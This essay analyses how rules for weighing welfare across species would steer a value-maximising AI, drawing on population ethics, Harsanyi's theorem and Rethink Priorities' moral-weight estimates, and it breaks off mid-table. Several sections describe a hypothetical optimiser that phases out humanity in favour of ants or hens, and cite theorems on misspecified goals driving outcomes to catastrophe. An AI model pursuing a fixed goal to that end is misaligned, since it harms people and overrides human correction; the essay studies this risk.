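# How rules for weighing and adding up welfare across species shape what a powerful AI would do to humans and animals

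## What a value-maximising system needs to be told

Humans share the planet with a vast number of other animals, many of which can probably feel pleasure and pain, and computers may one day run minds that can too. Comparing futures that treat these beings differently requires deciding how to weigh the welfare of one kind against that of another. Philosophers have mostly asked this question about small choices that people can revise, such as what to eat or which charities to fund. A very powerful AI could apply a single rule to all the land, energy and matter within its reach, so a modest difference between two rules might determine whether the resulting world contains humans, some other species, machine minds or nobody.

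An optimiser is a system that picks whichever available action scores highest on its measure of value. A moral patient is a being whose interests count for its own sake. Most philosophers accept that a being qualifies if it is sentient, meaning it can have experiences that feel good or bad. Welfare is how well a being's life goes for that being.

### The specification problem

An optimiser needs a measure of value before it can choose anything, and someone has to either write one down or arrange for the system to learn it. The specification problem is the problem of stating or teaching a goal that, when maximised, gives what the designer intended. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) traces this problem to the difficulty of putting high-level human goals into exact mathematical form, and adds that even a single person rarely has one coherent set of preferences.

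In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled a machine whose goal includes only some of the features of the world that a person cares about. Resources in the model are limited, so the machine can increase the features in its goal by taking resources from those left out. They worked out the conditions under which maximising such a goal indefinitely drives the person's overall utility arbitrarily low.

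Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a harsher result in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They assume a designer with true preferences over outcomes, and an agent that maximises a fixed stand-in for those preferences. To define catastrophe, they compare two robots built with no information about what the designer wants. One has an untrained network for a controller, so it falls over and lies there. The other is superintelligent and maximises a random reward function, and because it is so capable, it rearranges the world to suit that function, probably with terrible results. Under the paper's conditions, a very capable agent can safely maximise a goal only if the goal contains a prohibitively large amount of information about the designer's wishes. With less information, safety comes from limiting the agent's capability, and they prove that the right limit even produces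 good outcomes.

These theorems are about models, and how well they apply to a real system depends on how much freedom that system has. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) cautions that incompleteness alone does not make a specification unsafe, because the task, the environment and the available actions also matter. A thermostat with a crude goal is harmless, but a system that can reallocate most of the world's resources is close to the worst case.

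The optimiser is also an idealisation. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that a rational agent need not maximise expected utility, and that engineers can build tool-like systems whose preferences are locally consistent but do not reduce to a single score. They favour many systems, each held to norms suited to its role, over one system that maximises the preferences of humanity as a whole. If AI develops that way, the extreme outcomes described below are much less likely. The idealisation still helps show what a rule about welfare implies when nothing else restrains it.

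### Four choices

If the optimiser measures value as welfare, four inputs determine what it does. First, it needs a list of moral patients, or a test for recognising them. Second, it needs a moral weight for each one, which is the number that multiplies a being's welfare before it is combined with the welfare of others. Third, it needs an aggregation rule that turns the welfare of many beings into one ranking of outcomes. The most familiar is total utilitarianism, which ranks the outcome with the largest sum of welfare as best. Fourth, it needs to know each being's resource needs, meaning the energy, matter and space required to support it for a given time. The first three inputs are at least partly moral questions. Resource needs are a factual matter, and a capable system can discover them for itself and change them by breeding or engineering.

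The idea of moral weight combines capacity for welfare and moral status, which Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of helping animals, separated in a May 2020 report. Capacity for welfare is how good or bad a being's life can be. Moral status is how much a given amount of welfare matters because of whose it is. The philosopher Peter Singer holds that status has no degrees, so pains of equal intensity and length are equally bad in a mouse and a human. He can still say that capacities differ, and that a human dying of cancer probably suffers more than a mouse does because the human anticipates, remembers and understands more. Shelly Kagan, another philosopher, thinks that status does come in degrees, and that a unit of welfare is worth more when it belongs to a being of higher status.

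Both camps can use what Rethink Priorities calls status-adjusted welfare, which is the amount of welfare multiplied by a number between 0 and 1, where 0 means that the being does not count at all. Singer sets this number at 1 for every moral patient, while Kagan lets it vary. The Rethink Priorities report suggests that the ideal allocation of resources among animals is the one that maximises total status-adjusted welfare, at least for someone who thinks that only welfare has value and that one should always maximise it.

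Confusing the two ideas leads to counting the same difference twice. If a hen's welfare is 10 on a scale that also applies to humans, that figure already reflects any limits on the hen's capacity for welfare. A designer who then multiplies it by 0.1 "because hens feel less" is discounting for those limits a second time. A designer might instead multiply by 0.1 because they think a unit of welfare matters less in a hen than in a human, but that is a different and explicitly moral claim.

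Rethink Priorities restricts capacity for welfare to the normal range for typical members of a species. It says we could learn nothing about how to treat ordinary pigs from a pig genetically engineered for extreme pleasure. This restriction is sensible for a charity spending its budget over the next few decades. But an optimiser with advanced technology could choose which beings to make, so it would have strong reason to consider the engineered pig.

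### The basic model

Give each species a weight w, a welfare per individual u and a resource cost per individual r, and let n be the number of individuals in the world that the optimiser brings about. Here w stands for moral status, and u is in a unit common to all species, so that differences in capacity show up in u. With R for the total resources available, the optimiser's problem is:

maximise the sum over species of w·u·n, subject to the sum over species of r·n being no more than R.

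One unit of resources spent on a species supports 1/r individuals and so adds w·u/r to the total. Moving a unit from a species with a lower w·u/r to the species with the highest raises the total by the difference between the two, so the total is greatest when the species with the highest w·u/r gets all the resources. If two species tie for the highest, any split between them gives the same total. If every species has negative welfare, the optimiser leaves no individuals of any species.

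An example with invented numbers, and a million units of resources, shows how sharp this is.

| Species | Weight (w) | Welfare per individual (u) | Resource cost (r) | Value per unit of resources (w·u/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1 | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Pigs | 0.5 | 40 | 25 | 0.8 |
| Hens | 0.09 | 10 | 1 | 0.9 |

The optimiser creates 10,000 humans, no pigs and no hens, for a total of 1,000,000. If the weight of a hen rises from 0.09 to 0.11, the hens' ratio becomes 1.1, and the best world contains a million hens and no humans, for a total of 1,100,000. A half-and-half world of 5,000 humans and 500,000 hens scores less, at 1,050,000.

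In this example, the score changes gradually but the population changes abruptly. By the original weights, the all-hen world is worth 900,000, only 10 per cent below the best, so someone who compared the two rules by their scores would think them nearly interchangeable. The population can also flip without a change of moral opinion. If the hen's weight stays at 0.09 but the cost of keeping a hen falls from 1 to 0.85, the ratio rises to about 1.06, with the same result for the humans. The gap could be far wider with ants in place of hens and equal weights.

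"Species" here can mean any kind of being, including kinds that nobody has made yet. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay on how hard a near-best future would be to reach, derives the same structure from moral theory. If value grows in proportion to resources, and each parcel of resources adds value independently of the others, then some single arrangement yields the most value per unit of resources, and the best future repeats it as often as possible. The arrangement might be as large as a planet with a long history, or as small as a brief, simple bliss running on a computer the size of a sugar cube. According to the essay, the best arrangements are also probably far better than nearly all others, just as the most popular books far outsell the rest. This is a conjecture, though a reasonable one. If it is right, the winner in a real version of the table would lead by much more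 than 10 per cent.

### What softens the result

The model assumes that each individual's welfare doesn't depend on how many others there are, that no species depends on another, and that the millionth individual adds as much value as the first. All three assumptions are false in today's world, and dropping them makes the result less extreme.

With diminishing returns, the value from each species might grow with the square root of the resources it receives, multiplied by its ratio in the table. The optimiser then does best by dividing resources in proportion to the squares of those ratios, which gives humans about 41 per cent, hens 33 and pigs 26. Increasing the hen's weight from 0.09 to 0.11 raises the hens' share to about 42 per cent and lowers the humans' to 35. The same change that wiped out the humans before now reduces their share by a seventh. Crowding, which lowers each individual's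 welfare as numbers grow, has much the same effect.

Hens' dependence on humans gives humans less protection. Suppose that every thousand hens need one human keeper. At the higher hen weight, this group yields 1,200 units of value for 1,100 units of resources, which is still more value per unit than humans alone yield. The optimiser therefore creates about 909,000 hens and 909 humans. It keeps only as many humans as the hens need, and only until something that uses fewer resources can replace them.

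How much softening to expect at a very large scale is open to dispute. Crowding on one planet matters less to a system that can settle others. Value itself might still have a ceiling, so that more of a good thing eventually adds little. Forethought replies that if the ceiling applies to the universe as a whole, any one civilisation can affect so small a part of the total that value stays close to proportional over the range that matters. A ceiling on the difference that humanity itself makes would avoid this objection, but the essay finds most such views demanding for other reasons. The linear model therefore describes a farm poorly, but it may be a fair first guess about an optimiser with access to many star systems.

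### Population ethics and the Repugnant Conclusion

Because the optimiser chooses n, it has to rank worlds that contain different numbers of beings, which is the subject of population ethics, a branch of moral philosophy. The field's best-known puzzle is Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2006), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes his wording. The conclusion is that, compared with ten billion people who all have a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, other things equal, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Total utilitarianism implies this because, if the ten billion have a welfare of 100 each, any population of more than a trillion people with a welfare of 1 each has a larger sum.

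Parfit's comparison sets no limit on resources, but an optimiser with limited resources would choose the trillion lives only if a life at welfare 1 required less than a hundredth of the resources of a life at welfare 100. Still, when high welfare takes a lot of resources, the optimiser is pushed towards larger populations with lower welfare. In the table's terms, if a human life with welfare 40 required 25 units of resources, the optimiser would prefer 40,000 such people to either the 10,000 flourishing ones or the hens.

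One response is to stop judging outcomes by total welfare, but that alone does not avoid the problem. Arrhenius and Andersson (2022), in *The Repugnant Conclusion*, stress that it extends well beyond total utilitarianism to moral theories on which welfare matters at all. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, presents a short proof by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius that shows why. The proof starts with a very happy population. Making each member slightly happier and adding a great many people whose lives are only just good seems to make the outcome no worse. The next step evens out everyone's welfare at a level slightly above that of the people added. If enough people were added, someone who dislikes inequality will call this at least as good. Raising everyone's welfare a little, to a level that is still very low, makes the outcome better. Together,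 these steps imply that a huge population with lives barely worth living is better than the original happy one. Anyone who denies this conclusion has to reject one of the steps, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Eckersley concludes that systems with power over human lives should not maximise a single exact score. They could instead treat some pairs of outcomes as impossible to rank. The proof requires at least two uncertain comparisons in the chain. When a system meets such a pair, it might wait, ask a human supervisor or pick at random, but Eckersley finds none of these ideal.

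Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, argue from a series of proofs that no plausible theory avoids every version of the Repugnant Conclusion, including the theories designed to avoid it, so it is a mistake to reject a theory for implying it. They also think the puzzle matters little for policy, because real options are few and constrained. Even an impossibly fast fall in birth rates would leave about nine billion people in 2050 instead of ten. This argument is persuasive for climate policy but less reassuring for an optimiser, which might not face those constraints.

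### Leaving the choices to the system

Seth Baum (2020) argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that designers cannot avoid moral decisions by having an AI learn what people value. Before the learning starts, they must answer three questions: whose values to include (standing), how the system finds out what those values are (measurement), and how it combines them into one view that can guide action (aggregation).

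The result can depend on whose values count, how they are measured and how they are combined. Baum imagines robots that run factory farms and learn their values only from humans; they might continue the mistreatment of the animals, or worsen it. A review of 41 studies found that people discount the future at annual rates anywhere from minus 6 per cent to infinity, with much of the spread apparently due to how they were asked. Cows and frogs cannot answer a questionnaire, so measuring their values depends more on the designer's assumptions. Giving everyone one vote no longer seems fair if bacteria are included, because they would outnumber all other voters, or if an AI with a vote makes a million copies of itself.

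A process can, however, correct its own starting point. Baum uses the example of women's suffrage, which men granted by voting for it, to argue that the original set-up governs every later change. The example does show that no starting point is neutral, but it also shows that a bad one can improve, provided that those with standing come to care about those without it while the process is still open to revision.

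Current methods often train a system on the judgements of many people. Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that choosing how to merge those judgements is itself a moral decision, and that building it into a trained model makes it harder to see. Eckersley adds that learning does not avoid the impossibility proofs. If a trained network ranks all outcomes on one scale, its ranking must violate at least one of the intuitions used in those proofs, whether or not anyone wrote the ranking down.

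The most ambitious scheme of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. Under CEV, an AI should do what people would agree in wanting if they knew more and thought longer. In the standard version, the extrapolation base (the beings whose wishes the AI extrapolates and combines) contains only humans now alive. Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* points out that this choice already answers the question of standing. It also extends Baum's three questions from ethical views to interests, which a hen has even if it holds no ethical views. Baum notes that a system with a fixed goal of maximising welfare faces parallel questions, such as whether future generations and copied AIs count. If they do, their welfare could dominate the sum because there could be so many of them.

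## Counting every sentient being equally and adding up

The simplest rule a designer could choose gives every species the same moral status, adds up everyone's welfare and ranks worlds by the sum. Its supporters need to show that a being's species is no reason to give its welfare less weight, and that adding is the right way to combine the welfare of different beings.

### The case against a discount for species

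Jeremy Bentham, a founder of utilitarianism, argued in 1789 that neither reason nor language can separate all humans from all animals, since a grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old baby. He thought moral concern should depend on whether a being can suffer. Any mental ability demanding enough to exclude every animal will also exclude some humans, which the *Study Guide* to Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* calls the argument from marginal cases.

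Singer (1989), in *All Animals Are Equal*, starts from the campaigns against racial and sexual discrimination. People differ in their abilities, so equality among humans cannot depend on their being alike. In *Equality for Animals?* he argues that it depends on the equal consideration of interests, and that anyone who accepts this principle for humans is committed to it for other species too. The principle gives a being's interests "the same weight as the like interests of any other being" (Singer, quoted in TheCollector's *What is Peter Singer's Principle of Equal Consideration?*). Equal consideration can still lead to different treatment. For example, dogs have no use for a right to vote because they cannot vote.

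These arguments are strong against discounting a being's welfare because of its species, but weaker against discounting it for lesser mental capacities, provided that whoever proposes this discount also applies it to human infants.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

For a long time utilitarians took the adding for granted. The economist John Harsanyi supplied an argument for it in 1955, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, call his work a strong candidate for the last century's most important contribution to ethical theory. In their version, the theorem has three premises:

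1. What is good for each individual fits expected utility theory. That is, each outcome has a number, called its utility, and the value of a gamble is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.
2. What is good overall also fits expected utility theory.
3. If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This is the Pareto principle, applied before anyone knows how the gamble turns out.

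The conclusion is that the overall value of an outcome is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove this with an example of two people and some fruit, but the same proof works for a human and an ant. Suppose each one's utility runs from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best, and overall value runs from 0, when both have their worst, to 1, when both have their best. We can then compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives the human a utility of a and the ant a utility of b, and tails gives both 0. In the second, heads gives the human a and the ant 0, and tails gives the human 0 and the ant b. In both tosses, the human has an even chance of a and the ant has an even chance of b, so by the Pareto principle, the tosses are equally good. The value of (a, b) therefore equals the value of (a, 0) plus the value of (0, b).

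While the ant stays at 0, overall value has to follow the human's utility, so the value of (a, 0) is α·a. Here α is the overall value of the outcome in which the human has the best and the ant has the worst. By the same reasoning the value of (0, b) is β·b, and the total is:

overall value = α·a + β·b

The outcome that is best for both the human and the ant scores 1, so α and β must add up to 1. The Pareto principle makes each of them greater than zero, and the premises don't restrict them further. An optimiser with α = 0.5 satisfies the theorem, and so does one with α = 0.9999999, though the two would treat the human and the ant very differently.

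*Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (2018) reports that the weights may not be unique unless, for every individual, there is some pair of gambles between which everyone else is indifferent but that individual is not. The economist Amartya Sen also objected that nobody can fix the weights independently of the utilities. If someone doubles every number on the ant's scale and halves the ant's weight, β, every comparison between outcomes stays the same. "Ants have a weight of one" therefore means nothing until someone has chosen a unit for ant welfare. Mononen shows in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that the weights and utilities can often be told apart, but only by giving up expected utility theory.

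Getting from the theorem to Singer's view requires another moral premise. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use a principle of impartiality, on which swapping two individuals' levels of well-being makes an outcome neither better nor worse. This makes sense only if well-being can be compared between individuals. Given the principle, the same utility scale applies to everyone, but this leaves open how high or low on that scale an ant's life can go. Even then, as Sen pointed out, utility might rise more and more slowly as well-being rises. Maximising total utility would then favour those who are worse off, and might not maximise total well-being.

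*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the result to an AI that has to combine many people's preferences. The post argues that unless the AI maximises some weighted sum of their utilities, it risks choosing an option that everyone thinks is worse than another. A commenter on the post raises Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a being that gets far more utility from resources than anyone else. The reply is that a designer can give the monster's utility a small weight. The theorem permits this, so it does little to settle whose interests should take priority.

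The post also assumes a fixed population, and warns that if the population could change, an AI would have reasons to create, destroy or modify individuals to increase the sum. The optimiser in the basic model can change the population, so it would have these reasons. Harsanyi's argument supports adding up the welfare of a given set of beings, but a separate argument is needed to show that a world is better for containing more of them.

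Even with a fixed set of beings, the result can depend entirely on how many are in each group. *Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* uses the phrase "utility legion" for a large group whose members would all benefit from our actions. According to the paper, one consequence of this way of thinking is a strong case for putting animal welfare ahead of human welfare.

### Ants in place of humans

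Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment, has worked out what an optimiser would do if it gave every sentient animal equal weight. He rescales each animal's utility so that the distance from a life just worth living to the best possible life is the same for all. This is meant to prevent utility monsters, but he argues that it turns ants into them, because ants need so little.

He estimates that there are around 20 quadrillion ants on Earth. With about 8 billion humans, that makes 2.5 million ants for each human, so ants dominate the sum. Human well-being then has almost no effect on the AI's decisions, and the AI mainly provides food and healthcare for ants.

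Humans could still survive even if ants outweigh them in the total. Dearnaley estimates that an ant needs about one ten-millionth of the resources a human does, so all the ants now alive need about as much as 2 billion humans would. If the ants' needs have a limit, an optimiser concerned only with existing beings could meet them all and still have plenty left for people.

This rule endangers humans if the optimiser can choose how many of each species exist. The resources that keep one person comfortable could keep ten million more ants comfortable, so replacing the person with ants raises total welfare. Replacing all 8 billion humans would make room for another 80 quadrillion ants and raise the total about fivefold. The optimiser wouldn't have to kill anyone to do this. In Dearnaley's scenario, it reduces the human population humanely, which it could do by lowering the birth rate.

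These two effects have different thresholds. In the table below, a human's weight covers both capacity for welfare and moral status, and an ant's weight is 1.

| Weight of one human | All living humans against all living ants | Humans against ants, per unit of resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ants ahead, 2.5 million to 1 | Ants ahead, 10 million to 1 |
| 1 million | Ants ahead, 2.5 to 1 | Ants ahead, 10 to 1 |
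| 5 million | Humans ahead, 2 to 1 | Ants ahead, 2 to 1 |
| 20 million | Humans ahead, 8 to 1 | Humans ahead, 2 to 1 |

The optimiser would phase humans out unless each human counted for more than 10 million ants. A weight of 5 million would not be enough, even though humanity would then outweigh all the ants alive. Dearnaley's proposed repairs therefore tie an animal's weight to the resources it needs.

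Smaller animals would soon replace ants in turn. Ants are large for animals with nervous systems, and if every individual has equal weight, the total is always highest with the species whose members need the fewest resources. Dearnaley's working definition of sentience covers any multicellular animal whose neurons let it sense and act in ways that help it survive, including dust mites, water fleas and a tiny nematode worm with 302 neurons. The smallest animal that meets the definition would fill the world, so choosing a definition of sentience also means choosing that species.

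A ban on extinction changes little. Dearnaley thinks that about a hundred humans would be enough to keep the species going if artificial insemination, using DNA synthesised from stored genetic data, prevented inbreeding. A hundred people need as much as a billion ants, which is one hundred-millionth of what the enlarged ant population would need. The optimiser could obey the ban using a tiny share of its resources, and it would have no reason to keep more people than the ban required.

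The weakest part of the calculation is its estimate of the resources an ant needs. The figure of ten million covers only the needs of an ant's body, but a flourishing ant might also need protection from disease and predators, which Dearnaley imagines tiny robots providing. Even if that care took a hundred times the resources of the ant itself, the calculation would still favor ants, because the resources for one human would support about 100,000 of them. The result would change only if each ant's robots used nearly as many resources as a human does.

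### Equal interests and equal individuals

Dearnaley presents equal weight for all sentient beings as the broad consensus of academic moral philosophers. When he made a similar point in an online exchange, his correspondent replied that philosophers agree only that sentience is enough to give a being some moral status. Dearnaley accepted the word "some", but maintained that any weighting within a few orders of magnitude of equality would still lead to human extinction.

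Singer's principle gives equal weight to like interests, which does not imply equal weight per individual. If the worst an ant can feel is a faint discomfort, that discomfort counts only as much as a faint discomfort in a human. In the basic model, Singer sets the weight w to 1 for everyone and treats each being's welfare u as an empirical question. Dearnaley instead rescales u to have the same range for every animal, so the best ant life contributes as much as the best human life.

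In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) review several recent books on the moral standing of animals and machines, including *The Moral Circle* by the philosopher Jeff Sebo. They list equal consideration of interests and the equal weight of moral patients as separate views, and Sebo thinks each has a real chance of being right. On the second view, the best possible elephant life counts for no more than the best possible ant life. They test Sebo's views in combination on a case where a runaway trolley will hit either a human stranger or two ants. It seems that anyone who accepts all of the views must steer the trolley towards the human. Someone who accepts only equal consideration can save the human, as long as each ant has less than half as much at stake as the human does.

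That person still has to worry about large numbers. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong suppose that an insect can have at least a millionth as much good or bad experience as an average human, which they consider a reasonable scientific view. There are about 10 quintillion insects, which together would count for as much as 10 trillion humans, over a thousand times the present population. The second row of the table applies the same supposition to ants, which come out ahead of humans by 10 to 1 per unit of resources.

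Singer's principle therefore does not doom humans by itself, but it does if an ant's capacity for welfare is more than about a ten-millionth of a human's and its life can be good. Nobody has measured anything like this, and estimates based on brains or behaviour are very uncertain. But a ten-millionth is so small that it would be rash to rely on ants falling below it, unless they feel nothing at all.

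### Sebo's Rebugnant Conclusion

Sebo (2023), in *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, reaches a similar result without assuming that individuals have equal weight. He supposes that beings with larger brains and longer lives tend to have a greater capacity for welfare, so an insect has less than a human, though insects might still have more in total. If we had to choose between a human population and an ant population, and the ants would have more pleasure overall, utilitarianism implies that we should bring about the ants, other things being equal. The title plays on Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, with ants in place of people whose lives are barely worth living.

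A utilitarian could avoid this conclusion by denying that human and ant well-being are comparable, that the best world has the most pleasure in total, or that we must always bring about the best world. Sebo would rather accept the conclusion than give up some or all of these claims. He distrusts the feeling that it is absurd, because self-interest, bias towards our own species and difficulty in grasping large numbers would make it seem absurd even if it were true. He was also among the 29 economists and philosophers behind a joint statement in the journal *Utilitas*. *Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not necessary* quotes the statement's central claim, that an adequate approach to population ethics need not avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. This claim is weaker than Sebo's own position, since it means only that implying the conclusion does not by itself refute a theory.

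Sebo argues against acting on this now. We know how to give humans good lives, but we have little idea how to do so for insects, many of which have huge numbers of young that mostly die early. If insect lives contain more suffering than pleasure, creating more of them makes things worse. Humanity may also need to survive for there to be many happy beings of any kind in the distant future. He guesses that utilitarianism doesn't require us to prioritise creating small animals in the near future, although we should consider them much more than we do. In the long run, he thinks the best population will probably consist of either far more and far smaller beings than us or far fewer and far larger ones, and that some of these beings might be digital.

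Sebo also removes the lower limit that a definition of sentience places on which beings count in Dearnaley's argument. In what he calls "Pascal's bugging", microbes have an astronomically low chance of being sentient and almost no welfare if they are. A utilitarian who goes by expected value multiplies that chance by the welfare and by the number of microbes, and with enough microbes the product exceeds the expected welfare of all larger animals. An optimiser with limited resources would keep moving to smaller beings as long as their expected welfare fell more slowly than their resource needs. Sebo mentions that ignoring extremely small probabilities would avoid this result, but doing so departs from standard decision theory.

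Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong object that Sebo brings readers close to a radical conclusion, then backs away for practical reasons that might not last. The objection is especially strong for an optimiser. Sebo expects the practical obstacles to shrink as we learn more about small animals and how to help them, and a very capable AI could learn this quickly. It could also look after the insects itself, so it would no longer need humans as caretakers. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong leave open whether to accept the conclusion or to treat it as proof that one of the premises is false. People can still make that choice, but an optimiser that already has the premises as its fixed goal would have no reason to reconsider them.

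## Weighting by capacity for welfare

If a powerful AI counts equal amounts of welfare equally, how it treats humans depends on how much welfare other animals can have. On this approach, a being's moral weight represents its capacity for welfare, and every being has the same moral status. The most careful estimates of this capacity cover farmed animals, including a few insects.

### What the Moral Weight Project measures

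The philosopher Bob Fischer led the largest attempt at such weighting, Rethink Priorities' Moral Weight Project, which ran from May 2021 to February 2023 and compared 11 farmed species with humans. Fischer explains in *New Open Access Book* that the team then reworked the results into a book, *Weighing animal welfare* (2024).

Rethink Priorities' *An Introduction to the Moral Weight Project* lists four assumptions. The first two are utilitarianism and hedonism, the view that welfare consists only of experiences that feel good or bad. The third is that a being's best experiences are as good as its worst are bad. The fourth is Singer's view that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them.

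The project estimates each species' welfare range, the gap between the best and worst states a typical member can be in at a given moment. For humans, it takes the best state to be the average welfare of an average person in full health, rather than the greatest bliss a human brain could produce. Multiplying the range by lifespan gives capacity for welfare over a whole life. An animal with half a human's range and a lifespan of 10 years instead of 80 has a sixteenth of a human's capacity. Rethink Priorities thinks these lifetime totals rarely matter in practice, because charities seldom have to choose between creating animals and creating humans. An optimiser would face that choice all the time, but it could still ignore lifespan, because eight such animals living one after another fill the same 80 years as one human. The comparison therefore depends on the range and on the resources each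 being uses per year.

A hypothetical example from Rethink Priorities shows how a welfare range becomes a weight. In the example, a hen's range is 10 per cent of a human's. On average, a caged hen's welfare is halfway from neutral to the worst a hen can experience, and a cage-free hen's is a quarter of the way. Moving a hen from a cage to a cage-free barn therefore gains 25 per cent of the negative half of her range, which equals 2.5 per cent of the positive half of a human's. A year of that improvement for one hen is worth 0.025 years of healthy human life.

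### From behaviour to a number

No instrument measures how intense a feeling is, so the team looked for indirect signs. They began with theories of what pleasure and pain evolved to do, such as helping animals learn or letting them compare different options on a single scale. On these theories, animals that feel more intensely might also tend to have complex concepts, make complex decisions and have rich emotional lives. The team chose traits that could indicate each of these and searched the scientific literature for evidence of them.

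The search covered more than 90 traits. Rethink Priorities' *The Welfare Range Table* reports that studies rarely show that an animal lacks a trait, that less is known about most invertebrates than about land vertebrates, and that many of the biggest gaps in the evidence concern emotions. The team treated missing data as evidence for a smaller welfare range, which penalises animals that nobody has studied.

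The project's researchers then built several models to estimate each species' welfare range from its traits. They left four of these out of their first published estimates. They excluded an "equality model", which gives every species the same range, because critics could have accused them of favouring animals from the start. Another model was missing too much data, and the other two relied on assumptions beyond the project's main ones. The researchers sampled repeatedly from the remaining models to get a spread of values for each species.

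The team then adjusted the ranges in two ways. The first adjustment was for speed of experience, since some animals may experience more moments per second than humans do. One possible sign is how fast a light must flicker before the animal sees it as steady, and the team gave this a 40 per cent chance of roughly tracking the speed of experience. Second, the team multiplied each range by the probability that the animal is sentient. For example, a bee with a 50 per cent chance of being sentient, and a range of 0.2 if sentient, would have an adjusted range of 0.1. *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* gives mean probabilities of 0.93 for pigs, 0.88 for chickens, 0.47 for bees, 0.30 for ants and 0.08 for silkworms.

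These are some of the adjusted ranges in Rethink Priorities' first set of estimates, with a human at 1:

| Species | Median | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0 to 0.568 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |
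| Black soldier flies | 0.013 | 0 to 0.196 |
| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 |

The team calls the numbers placeholders. They find it implausible that bees rank above salmon, but they left the result in place because they had no principled way to correct it. Their considered views are less precise. If hedonism is true and the animals are sentient, they see a 65 per cent chance that the nonhuman vertebrates' welfare ranges are within a factor of ten of a human's, and a 60 per cent chance that the invertebrates' ranges are within a factor of a hundred of the nonhuman vertebrates'.

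The book revised the figures, and the team now stands by the new ones. The figure for pigs fell slightly to 0.44 and the figure for chickens rose to 0.40, but shrimp rose from 0.031 to 0.27 and black soldier flies from 0.013 to 0.073. The book gives no figure for silkworms or other larvae. A charity can tolerate a ninefold revision to the shrimp figure, since its other estimates are at least as rough, but a revision that large could change which species an optimiser chooses if it puts everything into the one with the best ratio.

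### How much to trust the ranges

Brobin (2026), in *Reasons To Be Skeptical of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, objects that the most influential model adds up traits, scoring each as present or absent. Shrimp and bonobos both count as social, though bonobos probably have far more complex social lives. The list has 48 traits, and a list of 5,000 would probably widen the gaps between species, because cognitively sophisticated animals have a much larger number of narrow abilities. Multiplying the traits' effects instead of adding them would also give very different ranges. According to Brobin, the team included the equality model among those it combined, which may partly explain why the later figures for small animals are higher.

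In reply to the post, Fischer agreed with all these limitations and said that nobody should trust the "toy models" on their own. Filling gaps in the research would raise the figures for fish and flies, while grading traits by degree would lower them. Fischer defends the models as the product of a wider argument that, if hedonism is true, species probably differ little, and anyone who proposes a large difference has to justify it.

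The starting assumption matters more than any single trait, because the evidence is too thin to move a researcher far from it. A researcher who assumes near-equality and departs from it only on evidence will find modest differences between humans and insects we know almost nothing about, while one who starts from the difference in brain size will find enormous differences.

The assumption of hedonism also affects estimates of capacity for welfare, though perhaps less. Rethink Priorities' *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates* argues that pleasure and pain make up a large part of welfare on any plausible theory, so dropping hedonism would probably change the estimated differences between humans and animals by less than a factor of ten.

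### Counting neurons

The obvious alternative is to weigh animals by brain size. Feeling pain seems to require some way of representing the body, registering intensity and connecting both to behaviour, which takes processing power. Brian Tomasik mentions another argument in *Two Envelopes Problem for Brain Size and Moral Uncertainty*, an essay on the website Reducing Suffering. If someone gradually split one mind into two, it would be odd for the total moral importance to double. Weighting by brain size avoids this doubling. But an animal responds to its surroundings as a single unit, no matter how many neurons contribute, and this unity might be part of what we care about.

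Rethink Priorities' report on neuron counts lists practical objections. A brain's processing power also depends on how fast its neurons fire, how they connect and how densely they are packed. Many neurons have nothing to do with welfare, and larger bodies need more of them just to sense and move. Tomasik, for example, cites an estimate that elephants have 257 billion neurons, around three times as many as humans, but that 98 per cent of these are in the cerebellum, which he thinks may count for less than the cortex. Rethink Priorities concludes that neuron counts should contribute to an overall score but not be the only measure.

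Both approaches give a range of possible weights. An optimiser would find humans worth keeping only if weight rises steeply enough with brain size.

### The break-even power

Dearnaley's figures allow a simple test. He puts a human brain at about 10^14 synapses (the connections between neurons) and an ant's at about 10^8, a ratio of a million. A human also needs about ten million times the resources of an ant. Suppose that weight grows as the number of synapses raised to some power a. A human then counts for 10^(6a) ants, and the resources for one human support 10^7 ants, so the ants' advantage per unit of resources is:

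10^7 ÷ 10^(6a) = 10^(7 − 6a)

The two are level when 6a = 7, so the break-even power is 7/6, or about 1.17.

| How weight depends on synapses | Ants equal to one human | Value per unit of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (a = 0) | 1 | Ants ahead, 10 million to 1 |
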